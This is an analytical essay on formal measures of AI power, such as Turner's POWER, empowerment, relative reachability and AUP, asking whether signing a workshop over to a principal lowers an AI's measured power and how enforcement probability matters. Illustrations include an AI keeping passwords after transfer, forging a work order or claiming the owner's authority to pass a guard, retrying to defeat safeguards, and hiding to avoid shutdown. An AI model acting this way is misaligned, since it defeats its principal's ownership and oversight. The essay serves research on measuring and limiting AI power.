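# Physical control and legal ownership in formal measures of AI power

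## What AI power measures count, and what it means to own or control a thing

A formal measure of an AI's power is a number that researchers compute from what the AI could bring about in a modelled world. Some of these measures come from work on whether AI systems tend to acquire power, and others from attempts to stop a system from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. The best-known ones contain no term for ownership, so signing assets over to a human may not lower an AI's measured power, even though it looks like the obvious way to do so.

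Suppose an AI builds a workshop for its principal, the person or organization it acts for. The workshop can stand idle or make any one of four products, and software runs everything in it, from the door locks to the machine tools. The AI then transfers legal ownership to the principal but keeps the passwords, and the machines respond to the same commands as before. Whether the AI's power has fallen depends on what the measures count and on what people mean when they say that somebody "has" a workshop.

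### States, actions, policies and rewards

The measures all describe the world using states, actions and a transition rule. A *state* is a full description of the modelled world at one moment, for example that the workshop is idle, the door is locked and the AI's account is active. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as sending a start command to the lathe. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. For example, the lathe might start 99 times in 100 if the command comes with a valid password, and never without one.

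A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which is higher when the state suits some goal better. For example, it might give 1 to "the workshop is making chairs" and 0 to every other state. Most models also include a *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much. Together, these make a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards.

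### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ, R) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, representing one goal the agent might have. V is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot change it. E averages over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that the modeller picks. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and returns the result to the scale of a single step's reward, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, POWER does too.

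The paper works through small cases in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two, because the best policy for each reward function settles in the better state. If the agent can visit the other state but has to come straight back, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, because the agent benefits from the better state only every other step. It follows from the definition that an agent able to reach any of n states in one step, and to remain in whichever it picks, has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so each new option adds less than the one before. The same calculation can be applied to the workshop, with its idle state and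 four products.

Measuring power by the best possible policy can credit an agent with outcomes it does not know how to reach. For example, some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues concede that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions, exactly two of which lead to end states it cannot otherwise reach. The agent gets the best of five reward draws if it knows those two actions, and the best of three if it does not. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, these average 5/6 and 3/4 respectively (a calculation from their definition).

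A policy that types the correct twenty-character password exists whether or not the AI remembers the password. Plain POWER can therefore give the same score to an AI that kept the workshop's passwords and to one that deleted them. A modeller who wants deletion to affect the score has to use the variant or build the AI's ignorance into the model.

### Empowerment, relative reachability and AUP

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output, and defines empowerment as the capacity of that channel. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so four reachable states make 2 bits and eight make 3. In the paper's maze example,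 an agent can step in four directions or stay still, and its empowerment over five steps depends only on how many different squares it could end up on. The measure uses no reward function, but the modeller has to choose how many steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues show a case in which the answer keeps changing according to whether that number is odd or even. The modeller also chooses which parts of the state count, a choice that *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes explicit with a "sensor" that selects them. *Empowerment* opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, but its formula gives a borrowed corkscrew the same value as an owned one.

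*Relative reachability* began as a way to penalize side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first score how easily an agent can get from one state to another: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps the best route takes, and 0 if no route exists. They then compare the present state with a baseline state and average, over all states, the amount by which reachability has dropped:

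average over all s of max( reach(baseline, s) − reach(present, s), 0 )

Relative reachability penalizes an agent more for smashing a hundred vases than for smashing one, because the agent loses access to more states. A cruder test, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both the same maximum penalty. But the "max" with zero in relative reachability counts every gain as zero, so the measure misses any power the agent acquires. An AI that builds a workshop, and can then reach four new outcomes, adds nothing to its score by doing so.

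*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, removes that blind spot. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its main reward function plus a set of auxiliary ones, which can be random. For each action a they compute how well the agent could go on to pursue each auxiliary goal after taking it, and how well after doing nothing (written ∅), and they add up the differences regardless of sign:

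penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here Qᵢ is the best total reward still attainable on auxiliary goal i. AUP rescales the penalty, multiplies it by a weight that the designer sets, and subtracts it from the main reward. It counts gains as well as losses because an agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off is better able to pursue the auxiliary goals than if it were off, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. In tests on small grid worlds, five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Because AUP counts both gains and losses, it can penalize the AI for building the workshop and again for truly giving it up, by amounts that depend on which situation serves as the baseline.

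### Ability and intention

Each of these definitions uses an optimum, such as the best policy, the shortest route or the most informative mix of actions, and none has a term for what the agent is likely to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which computes the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, makes this distinction explicit. It uses the policy inside its formula only to score the state, and a different policy to predict the human's behaviour.

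Suppose two AIs have the same passwords to the same workshop. One would never touch a machine without the principal's consent, and the other would strip the workshop tonight. A measure of ability would give both the same score. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the rule of law. His argument is about what agents will pursue, whereas a measure of ability would give him the same score with or without those values.

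A score that measures only ability gives an AI no credit for scrupulously respecting its principal's ownership. Whether that is a defect depends on what the score is for. Crediting good intentions would require evidence of them, and intentions are the hardest thing to check. Thorstad himself concedes that an agent with bad goals may have reason to hide them. Scoring only ability avoids the need for this evidence.

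### How much the modeller decides

Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, and that a distribution that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the highest POWER. This dependence can make POWER badly misleading in the workshop example. If an idle workshop is the only goal in the distribution, an AI that can only leave the workshop idle scores 1, the same as an AI with full control of it.

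Their remedy is to take any distribution over rewards, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count the shuffles in which each state has the higher POWER. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has the higher POWER in at least as many shuffles as the second. This method ranks some pairs of states, but the value of POWER still depends on the distribution chosen, and there is no ranking when neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

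In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar limit using decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. He defends the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but he also proves that no notion of power with that property can rank every set of options. If an AI swaps a workshop for a delivery van, it may well have more power for some goals and less for others. In that case, we can't say whether its power has fallen without specifying which goals matter.

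In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) mainly objects to the theorems that Turner and colleagues build on their measure, according to which most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. He argues that a case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the theorems establish only related claims. They use a model too simple to describe human thought for agents supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity, they assume almost nothing about what designers will do, and they leave out moral understanding. He adds that simple technical fixes would address some of the dangers they identify. Turner and colleagues do say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Nearly all of these objections leave the measure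 unaffected. Moral understanding, for example, may change how an AI uses a password, but the password gives access to the same things either way.

Thorstad's objection to the notion of power itself still applies. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, rather than its power *over people*, so a high score does not show that an AI dominates anyone. Thorstad notes that an agent that regards shutdown as best could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

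His "Dreamland" example does too. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent moves about freely, counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems now favour going in. With independent, uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for one shutdown state and 9/10 for nine sheep-counting states, compared with 2/3 for the agent that can choose between two real alternatives. POWER rises only because the modeller has described harmless idleness in finer detail.

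Thorstad uses the case to pose a dilemma about behaviour. Either sophisticated agents would see that the dream states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, or they would walk into Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remove. For the measure, the problem again seems to be the reward distribution. If rewards are independent, nine ways of counting sheep get nine unrelated rewards. A modeller can give similar states similar rewards, and probably should, but must then judge which differences are real. Anyone comparing an AI's POWER before and after a transfer should hold that judgement fixed.

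### Title, possession, physical control and permission

Everyday speech uses "own" and "have" for several different relations between a person and a thing. Suppose a woman stores her piano with a warehouse keeper while she moves house. She has *title*, the legal status of being the piano's owner, even when the building is shut and she cannot get to it. The keeper has *possession*, meaning that the piano is in his custody, and the law will generally protect that custody against a stranger who tries to take the piano. His *permission*, meaning what he may do with the piano without wronging her, is narrow. He may store it and move it away from a leaking pipe, but he may not lend it to someone else.

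His *physical control*, the causal ability to determine what happens to the thing, goes much further. He could lend it to the dance band anyway, or chop it up. Physical control also doesn't require being near the piano. If the building has an electronic lock, a technician two towns away may be able to decide who gets in, though he neither owns nor has custody of anything there. A burglar who has copied the door code has some physical control before he steals anything, even without title or permission.

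A state-based measure directly captures only physical control, because its transition rule describes which outcome follows from each action in each state. Title, possession and permission affect the score only through what they cause, such as a guard stopping the van or a court order getting the locks changed.

The signature gave the principal title to the workshop. If the principal's staff move in, the principal also has possession and decides what the AI is permitted to do. Physical control belongs to whoever can make the machines run, which still includes the AI. The signature lowers the AI's score only if it changes what happens the next time the AI logs in.

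## What happens when ownership is only a record

In the extreme case of a transfer on paper, a signature changes the legal owner but doesn't affect the AI's access. Nobody reads the register of title, nobody changes the locks, and the AI's passwords still work. This case is worth calculating exactly because a modeller can produce an apparent loss of power just by describing the states differently.

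### The workshop in numbers

The workshop has five lasting outcomes. It can stand idle, or it can make chairs, tables, shelves or crates for as long as whoever controls it likes. An AI in control can switch it from any of these to any other without fail. During a switch, the workshop passes through short-lived states, such as when a lathe is waiting for a new cutting head.

In the POWER calculation, each outcome has its own random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The discount rate γ is set close to 1, so the states the AI only passes through carry almost no weight. If a switch takes three steps and γ is 0.999, those steps make up about 0.3% of the total, and their share approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so its limiting value closely approximates its value when γ is just below 1. Alternating between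 outcomes, such as making chairs one week and tables the next, adds nothing because the average of two rewards is never higher than the better one.

POWER is then the average of the largest of five draws. The formula n/(n + 1) for that average follows from the chance that all n draws fall below some number x, which is xⁿ:

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

With n = 5 this is 5/6, or 0.833. The AI's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if we look far enough ahead for any switch to be completed and count only the lasting outcomes. Like the other figures for the workshop, these are new calculations from the published definitions.

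### An entry that nothing depends on

We add a register with one entry, which names the owner as either "AI" or "principal". Whether a court would accept an AI as an owner doesn't matter yet, because the entry is only a word in a file. The model now has ten lasting states instead of five, each a pair such as (chairs, AI) or (chairs, principal). The entry doesn't affect the actions open to the AI or the probability of any physical result, and the rewards still depend only on what the workshop is doing.

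In one draw, the rewards might be 0.20 for idle, 0.55 for chairs, 0.91 for tables, 0.34 for shelves and 0.72 for crates. While the register entry is "AI", the best policy is to switch to tables and stay there, for a long-run reward of 0.91 per step. If somebody then changes the entry to "principal", the same commands still lead to tables, so the AI can still get 0.91. It can't get more, because any sequence of commands that earned more now would have earned more before. The same reasoning applies to every other draw, so the average of the best long-run reward stays at 5/6.

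Empowerment depends on the probability of each outcome for each sequence of commands. The new ownership entry changes none of these probabilities, so the channel capacity is still 2.32 bits. An AUP penalty would also be zero if its auxiliary goals concern what the workshop makes, because the AI can pursue each goal equally well whether it files the transfer or does nothing.

The reinforcement learning concept of *bisimulation* covers this case. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar when every action yields the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room where the positions of the dishes and how dirty they are matter to the task but the wallpaper does not. An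 inert legal title is irrelevant in the same way as the wallpaper. *DeepMDP* (2019) notes that bisimilar states must have the same optimal values. That property concerns one reward function at a time, while POWER averages over many. But (chairs, AI) and (chairs, principal) are bisimilar under every reward function that depends only on what the workshop does, so their optimal values agree for each of these functions, and so do the averages over them.

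The general result needs four assumptions. Whichever name is in the register, the AI must have the same actions available, and each action must have the same probability of each physical result. The rewards (or, for empowerment, the sensor readings) must depend only on physical outcomes. Finally, the measure must be calculated over the same policies before and after the change, which is not true of permitted power, for example. Under these assumptions, a change of title leaves POWER the same at every discount rate and for every distribution of rewards over physical outcomes, and it leaves empowerment the same at every horizon. The five products and the uniform rewards affect only the numerical values.

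It is harder to establish whether a real title is inert. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) reports, from earlier work, that bisimulation keeps only the variables that causally influence the reward, which makes the simplified model specific to a task. If a robot learns its model by opening door A, the model leaves out door B and doesn't help the robot open it. A model that leaves out the register could fail in the same way. Title may be irrelevant to whether the workshop makes chairs, but a bank may lend only to the registered owner, who could use the money to buy a second lathe. A modeller who adds a second lathe to the possible outcomes has to check again whether the title is inert.

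No one can carry out the check state by state for a real business with staff, lenders and insurers, either. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes exact bisimulation as infeasible in complex environments. It also covers agents that see only part of the world, for which bisimulation groups whole histories of observations and actions. An ownership entry could matter to such an agent simply as information. If the name in the register always changes the day before a locksmith comes, an AI that reads the register can predict the locksmith's visit.

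### A loss that comes from counting entries

If the rewards also distinguish states by title, (chairs, AI) and (chairs, principal) each get an independent draw. The AI starts as the registered owner and can file one irreversible transfer to the principal. Before filing, it can settle into any of ten outcomes, five with itself as the registered owner and five with the principal. Its POWER is 10/11, or 0.909, and its empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After filing, it has five outcomes left, so its POWER is 0.833 and its empowerment is 2.32 bits. The AI seems to have given up 0.076 of POWER and exactly one bit of empowerment.

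The workshop still responds to every command as it did before. The measure fell by one bit because the AI can no longer choose between two words in a register. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026, working draft) states the logarithm rule for whichever variables the modeller evaluates, which shows that the error comes from the choice of variables. If they describe only the workshop, the answer is 2.32 bits on both days. Adding the register raises the first day's answer by one bit.

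The apparent loss also depends on who can edit the register. The loss would disappear if the AI could file a transfer back, because it would then have ten outcomes both before and after. It would also disappear if only the principal could file transfers, since the AI would have five outcomes throughout (assuming it can count on the entry staying as it is).

| What the rewards depend on, and who can file | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
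|---|---|---|
| Physical outcomes only, anyone can file | 0.833; 2.32 bits | 0.833; 2.32 bits |
| Outcomes and title, AI can file once | 0.909; 3.32 bits | 0.833; 2.32 bits |
| Outcomes and title, AI can file and reverse | 0.909; 3.32 bits | 0.909; 3.32 bits |
| Outcomes and title, only the principal can file | 0.833; 2.32 bits | 0.833; 2.32 bits |

When only the principal can file, the AI's five outcomes after the transfer differ from the five before because each has a different name in the register. The scores match because one set is a relabelling of the other. One of Tarsney's definitions of power treats two sets of options as equal if swapping outcomes turns one into the other. POWER also gives the two sets equal scores when all the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. If the modeller's distribution favoured outcomes with the principal's name in the register, the scores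 would differ even though the AI could do the same things to the workshop.

The false loss comes from including the register in the list of outcomes, and changing the uniform rewards would not remove it. The same loss appears in Tarsney's simplest ranking, which uses no reward distribution. In that ranking, one position confers more power than another if it offers everything the other offers and more. Once the outcomes include the register, the AI's position before filing ranks strictly above its position afterwards.

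The size of the loss has little to do with the workshop. Suppose the form lets the AI choose among 19 possible recipients instead of one. With its own name, that makes 20 possible entries and 100 outcomes, for a POWER of 0.990 and an empowerment of 6.64 bits. A transfer to the same principal now appears to reduce the AI's POWER by 0.157, about twice as much as before, and its empowerment by 4.32 bits, because the form offers more recipients.

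Suppose instead that the AI has no control over the workshop, which stands idle whatever the AI does, but can still file the one transfer. Filing it lowers the AI's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, a drop of 0.167. An AI that never controlled the machines therefore appears to give up more than twice as much as one that had full control and kept it.

The closest published parallel is Thorstad's Dreamland, where a modeller raises an agent's POWER by adding more ways of counting sheep. Csaky describes the same problem for empowerment, which he says can come from a "settable distractor", a variable that the agent controls but that has no bearing on its task. For training agents, he proposes checking what would happen if someone set the variable to different values. If this would change neither later rewards nor the agent's later evidence about what it needs to know, his algorithm penalizes control over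 the variable. A legal title that nobody acts on fails this test, but it would pass if a locksmith acted on it.

### Whether the state already contains the law

A serious objection to this is that a state already contains the law. A state is a full description of the modelled world, so it includes the ink on a deed, the data on a register's disk, and what the judge, the guard and the locksmith know about the workshop. On this view, a measure based on complete states already accounts for ownership, and calling the title "inert" leaves out part of the world.

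A complete state does contain the documents and the people, but a deed's effect on the AI's power depends on how those people respond to it. Suppose identical deeds are filed in two towns that differ only in their clerks' habits. One clerk receives the transfer and calls a locksmith, who replaces the electronic lock the next morning, and the AI's password stops working. The other clerk stamps the form and puts it in a drawer, and the AI keeps control.

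The objection describes a common mistake. A modeller who includes the machines and the passwords but leaves out the clerk and the locksmith has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that legal title has no effect. The opposite mistake is to include the locksmith and then lower the AI's score further because it no longer has title, which counts the same effect twice.

Csaky's framework sensibly treats legal permission as a limit on an agent only where something checks it. He divides each interface through which an agent acts into a side the agent sets, such as a query or a prompt, and a side the environment sets, such as authorization, rate limits or human context. What the agent can control depends on both. If a server checks the AI's authorization before it starts a machine, withdrawing the authorization narrows what the AI can do. A lawyer might say that a contract clause also withdraws permission,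 but the clause has no such effect if no server or guard ever checks it.

A truly complete state would distinguish a deed in blue ink from one in black, and if each had its own reward, the AI's choice of ink would count as power. Whoever defines the measure therefore has to decide which differences count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) includes a "resolution convention" among the things that determine an agent's empowerment. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers a precedent for rewards, since it treats "featurized" utility functions, whose values depend on chosen features of a state.

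For the workshop, the features are the five physical outcomes, and from here on the rewards depend only on those. The register, the clerk and the locksmith stay in the state, where they can still affect the score by changing what the AI's commands do. The enforcement probability determines how reliably they do so. An AI might aim to make the principal the legal owner, and its ability to do that no longer adds to its score. This omission doesn't matter to a modeller who wants to know whether the AI can still run the lathe.

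## How enforcement turns ownership into a limit on the AI

Suppose the principal, who now owns the workshop, wants it to stand idle. The AI still has the workshop's passwords, but a guard watches the building and the machines' software checks some commands against a list of authorized users. If the AI tries to make anything, the guard or the software stops it with probability p before the attempt takes effect. We call p the *enforcement probability*. The transfer of ownership doesn't restrict the AI's use of the workshop if p = 0, and it prevents that use entirely if p = 1.

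### One attempt

Suppose first that the AI gets a single attempt, and that the workshop stays idle for good if the attempt fails. In any one draw of the rewards, let x be the reward for idle and m the reward for the best of the four products. If m is lower than x, the AI's best policy is to do nothing and collect x. If m is higher, its best policy is to try for m, which it gets with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it gets x. In both cases the value is

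(1 − p) × max(x, m) + p × x

In the earlier draw, idle was worth 0.20 and tables were worth 0.91. With p = 0.9, the AI can now expect 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.27. Over all draws, max(x, m) is the best of five random numbers and averages 5/6, while x averages 1/2, so

POWER = (1 − p) × 5/6 + p × 1/2 = 5/6 − p/3

Empowerment takes a little more work. The command to stay idle always leaves the workshop idle. A command to make chairs produces chairs with probability 1 − p and an idle workshop otherwise, so an idle workshop no longer reveals which command the AI sent. Let s be the probability that the workshop ends up making something, and let h be the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event. If the AI uses the four product commands equally often, the outcome carries h(s) + 2s bits, of which s × h(p)/(1 − p) bits are noise from enforcement. Choosing s to maximize the difference gives, for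 p up to 1/2,

empowerment = log₂(1 + 4(1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p)))

Above p = 1/2, the AI conveys the most information by never sending the idle command, because enforcement already produces plenty of idle outcomes. Each product command then gets through with probability 1 − p and carries 2 bits if it does, so empowerment is 2(1 − p) bits. The first formula would be slightly too high here, giving 0.21 bits instead of 0.20 at p = 0.9, because it would require the AI to send product commands more than 100% of the time.

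| Enforcement probability p | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 2.32 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 1.92 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.20 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 bits |

At p = 0.9, enforcement lowers the AI's POWER from 0.833 to 0.533. This removes 0.300 of the 0.333 that enforcement could remove, because an AI that can do nothing except leave the workshop idle still scores 0.5. Empowerment for such an AI is zero, and the 0.20 bits left at p = 0.9 are about 9% of the original 2.32. The remaining POWER is 64% of its original value, but that percentage overstates how much power the AI has kept because it includes the 0.5 that enforcement cannot remove.

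Using a single p for all four products is a simplification. A perfect lock on three products and none on the fourth leaves the AI with a free choice between two outcomes, so its POWER is 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit. Setting p = 0.5 for all four gives the same scores, but a principal who worries mostly about one product would care a great deal which arrangement is in place.

### Repeated attempts

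The table assumes that the AI tries once. If a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI, and each attempt fails independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability pⁿ, which replaces p in the formulas. At p = 0.9, ten attempts all fail only 35% of the time. POWER goes back up from 0.533 to 0.717, and empowerment from 0.20 to 1.31 bits.

A better guard doesn't help much if the AI can keep trying. At p = 0.99, it takes 69 attempts before the AI has an even chance of having got through, and software that sends one command a second makes 69 attempts in just over a minute. With no limit on attempts, the AI loses only the time it spends waiting. If each attempt takes one step, the result is

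POWER = 5/6 − (1/3) × p(1 − γ)/(1 − γp)

which is 0.830 for p = 0.9 and a discount rate γ of 0.999. As γ approaches 1, POWER returns to 5/6 for any p below 1.

Many real safeguards therefore penalize failed attempts. A cash machine, for example, keeps the card after a few wrong PINs. If the workshop's software deletes the AI's account after three failed commands, and the AI has no other way in, three attempts at p = 0.9 all fail with probability 0.729, and POWER is 0.590. Deleting the account after one failure returns POWER to 0.533.

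The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose p = 0.9 because there is a 90% chance that a locksmith has already changed the lock, and the AI doesn't know whether he has. If he has, every attempt fails. If he hasn't, the first attempt works. POWER is then 0.533 however many times the AI tries. Raising p to the number of attempts is correct only if the chance applies separately to each attempt, as with a guard who sometimes dozes, and not if it was settled once for all of them, as with the lock.

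The AI can also choose how to make its attempt. If the guard stops 90% of unexplained visits but only 30% of visits with a forged work order, the best policy uses the forged work order, so p is 0.3 and POWER is 0.733. An estimate of p based on intruders who use less effective methods than the AI will be too high.

### Prevention and punishment

Economists usually model law enforcement with a different probability, the chance of getting caught. The economist Kaushik Basu sets out this traditional model, in order to criticize it, in the slides for a lecture on his book: Basu (2018), in *The Republic of Beliefs*, considers an entrepreneur who expects revenue R from a coal mine that costs C to run. A new law then makes mining illegal. If the chance of getting caught is q and the fine is F, the mine is worthwhile only if

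R − C − qF > 0

Suppose a coal mining venture has revenue of 100 and costs of 70, with a 0.2 chance of being caught and fined 200. The expected fine is 40, so the venture loses 10 on average and a sensible entrepreneur stays out. The fine makes him less likely to mine, but he can still dig up as much coal as before, and POWER and empowerment measure what an agent is able to do.

The same goes for the workshop. If a court fines the AI a week after it starts making tables, and the fine doesn't affect the machines, the AI can still make tables, and both measures stay where they were. (A modeller could subtract the fine from the rewards, but the score would then mix what the AI can do to the workshop with how much it dislikes paying.)

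A fine lowers the measures if it takes away something the AI needs. Suppose the AI controls an account holding 100 and must spend 60 on timber after the first batch to keep production going. A fine of 30 leaves it with 70, so its POWER is still 0.833 even if a court is certain to impose the fine. A fine of 50 leaves it with too little for timber. If the court collects that fine with probability 0.9 before the AI can buy the timber, and the AI has no other source of money, the workshop ends up idle nine times in ten. POWER is then 0.533, the same as if a guard stopped the AI at the door equally often.

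Eviction falls between prevention and a fine. Suppose the AI can keep trying to take control of the machines and succeeds with probability 0.1 per step. Once it is in, the principal's staff remove it with probability d per step. In the long run, it controls the machines for a fraction 0.1/(0.1 + d) of the time, and POWER is 1/2 plus a third of that fraction. With d = 0.1, the AI is in control half the time and POWER is 0.667. With d = 0.01, POWER is 0.803. Enforcement after the AI gets in therefore lowers POWER if it physically ends the use, and lowers it more the sooner it happens.

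A program can detect a breach without enforcing the rule. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) writes a contract as executable code that requires a robotic guard dog to stay within 200 metres of home. In a test scenario where the dog is 250 metres away, the program correctly reports a violation but doesn't bring the dog back. Wiles says that the formal rules don't make anyone follow them. He suggests that enforcement against machines would have to work by controlling electricity, computing budgets, and access to data, networks and moving parts. Cutting an AI's computing budget as punishment can also directly reduce its power, provided that people still control the supply, a condition Wiles notes for electricity. Sanctions face further difficulties when an AI runs a company.

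Punishment can also limit the AI by deterring people it depends on. Suppose the AI needs a driver to deliver timber and has time to ask only one. If fear of a fine makes nine in ten drivers refuse, then p is 0.9. The threat changes how drivers respond, which is part of the AI's transition rule, even though the AI keeps its passwords and money.

### Where the enforcement probability comes from

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, argue that a law by itself changes nobody's options. A ban on theft doesn't affect anyone's ability to pick up an object or to lock up the person who did. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes all people and everything they could do, with physics determining the outcomes. Passing a law adds no actions to this game and changes no physical results. If people also care only about physical outcomes, and the law gives them no new information,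 then any pattern of behaviour that was stable before the law is still stable after it. (A pattern is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.)

These assumptions are close to those under which a change of title left POWER and empowerment unchanged. But that model assumed people behaved the same way before and after the transfer. Mailath and colleagues explain how a law or a deed could still matter, by moving people from one stable pattern of behavior to another. A law does not always have this effect. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years, while shops sold them openly and no official intervened. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there kept applying Mexican law long after it was no longer in force.

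In the sense used here, a person has authority over an outcome if he can bring it about just by saying so, given how everyone else will respond. An owner has this authority over a workshop if its guard stops whoever the owner tells him to stop. An AI also has it if it can get the guard to stand aside by claiming to speak for the owner.

To put the guard into the measure, we need a version of POWER with several players. Stavrianos developed one in a project that Turner mentored. In its simple form, every player acts once, at the same time, and player i's power is

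POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Here tᵢ is player i's randomly drawn goal, and aᵢ is an action. The list σ contains everyone's strategies, and σ₋ᵢ leaves out player i's. The function fᵢ gives the expected reward when player i takes action aᵢ and everyone else follows their strategies. For each goal, we find the best action against the strategies the others actually follow, then average over goals.

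If the other player is a guard who stops any unauthorized use with probability p, this definition again gives 5/6 − p/3. The enforcement formula is therefore a special case of multi-agent POWER in which p summarizes the guard's strategy. The project's original example was a team working on a shared task, where what you can achieve depends on whether your teammates help you, sabotage you or pursue their own goals. Here, p is 0 if the guard always complies with the AI and 1 if he always blocks unauthorized use. The result depends on the strategy the modeller attributes to the guard, so the modeller needs evidence for it.

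It also means that enforcement doesn't lower the AI's POWER unless someone carries it out. Suppose the AI gets 1 point if the lathe runs, the guard gets 1 point if it doesn't, and the guard could always stop it but sleeps through half his shifts. The AI tries to run the lathe, and its POWER is 0.5. The guard's POWER is 1, because his best response to the AI's attempt is to stay awake. Their POWER adds up to 1.5, although only one point is ever available. Stavrianos proves that when the players' rewards always add up to a constant, their POWER adds up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only when everyone is already playing a best response. If the guard always stays awake, the AI's POWER falls to 0 and his stays at 1.

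Enforcement also requires the principal to give something up. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could reduce the other's total reward by turning hostile for one step, again taking everybody's policies as given. In one of the paper's games, a player can choose an action worth 3 that the other player could reduce to 0, or an action worth 2 that the other player cannot reduce. The safe action gives up 1 point of reward to remove 3 points of exposure, so it is better for anyone who values a point of exposure at more than a third of a point of reward. A principal deciding whether to pay for a guard faces much the same trade-off.

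### Why a guard would act on a deed

So p depends on whether guards, clerks and locksmiths act on the deed. The traditional model of law assumes they do. According to Odorović's (2020) review of the book, Basu complains that this model treats enforcers as robots who automatically do what the law says. In the workshop, some enforcement may really be automatic, as when a lock checks every command against a list. But somebody has to take the AI off that list, and that person can forget, refuse or take a bribe.

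Basu's remedy is to include the enforcer as a player. In his example, two citizens each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and an enforcer chooses whether to enforce the law. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Enforcer does nothing | Enforcer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | citizens 7 each, enforcer 0 | citizens 7 each, enforcer 1 |
| One defects | defector 8, other 1, enforcer 2 | defector 6, other 1, enforcer 1 |
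| Both defect | citizens 2 each, enforcer 2 | citizens 0 each, enforcer 1 |

The game has two stable patterns in which each player picks a single action. In one, both citizens defect and the enforcer does nothing; in the other, both cooperate and the enforcer enforces. Enacting a law changes none of the numbers in the table. In Basu's view, the law works by leading everyone to expect one of the two patterns, and once they expect that pattern, following it is in their own interest.

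In the workshop, suppose the guard will challenge the AI's delivery van only if he expects the police to back him up, and the police will come only if they expect the guard to have checked the register first. These expectations can change p even if the building, passwords and laws stay the same. If everyone expects everyone else to take the register seriously, p might be 0.95 and the AI's POWER 0.517, but if everyone expects it to be ignored, p might be 0.05 and POWER 0.817.

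Basu's slides use India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidized grain to poor households, as an example of poorly enforced rights. According to the slides, 54% of the grain was diverted elsewhere in 2004–5 and about 44% in 2007–8. We can't calculate p from these figures alone, because they don't show how many attempted diversions somebody stopped. But they show that we can't assume p is close to 1 wherever the law grants a right.

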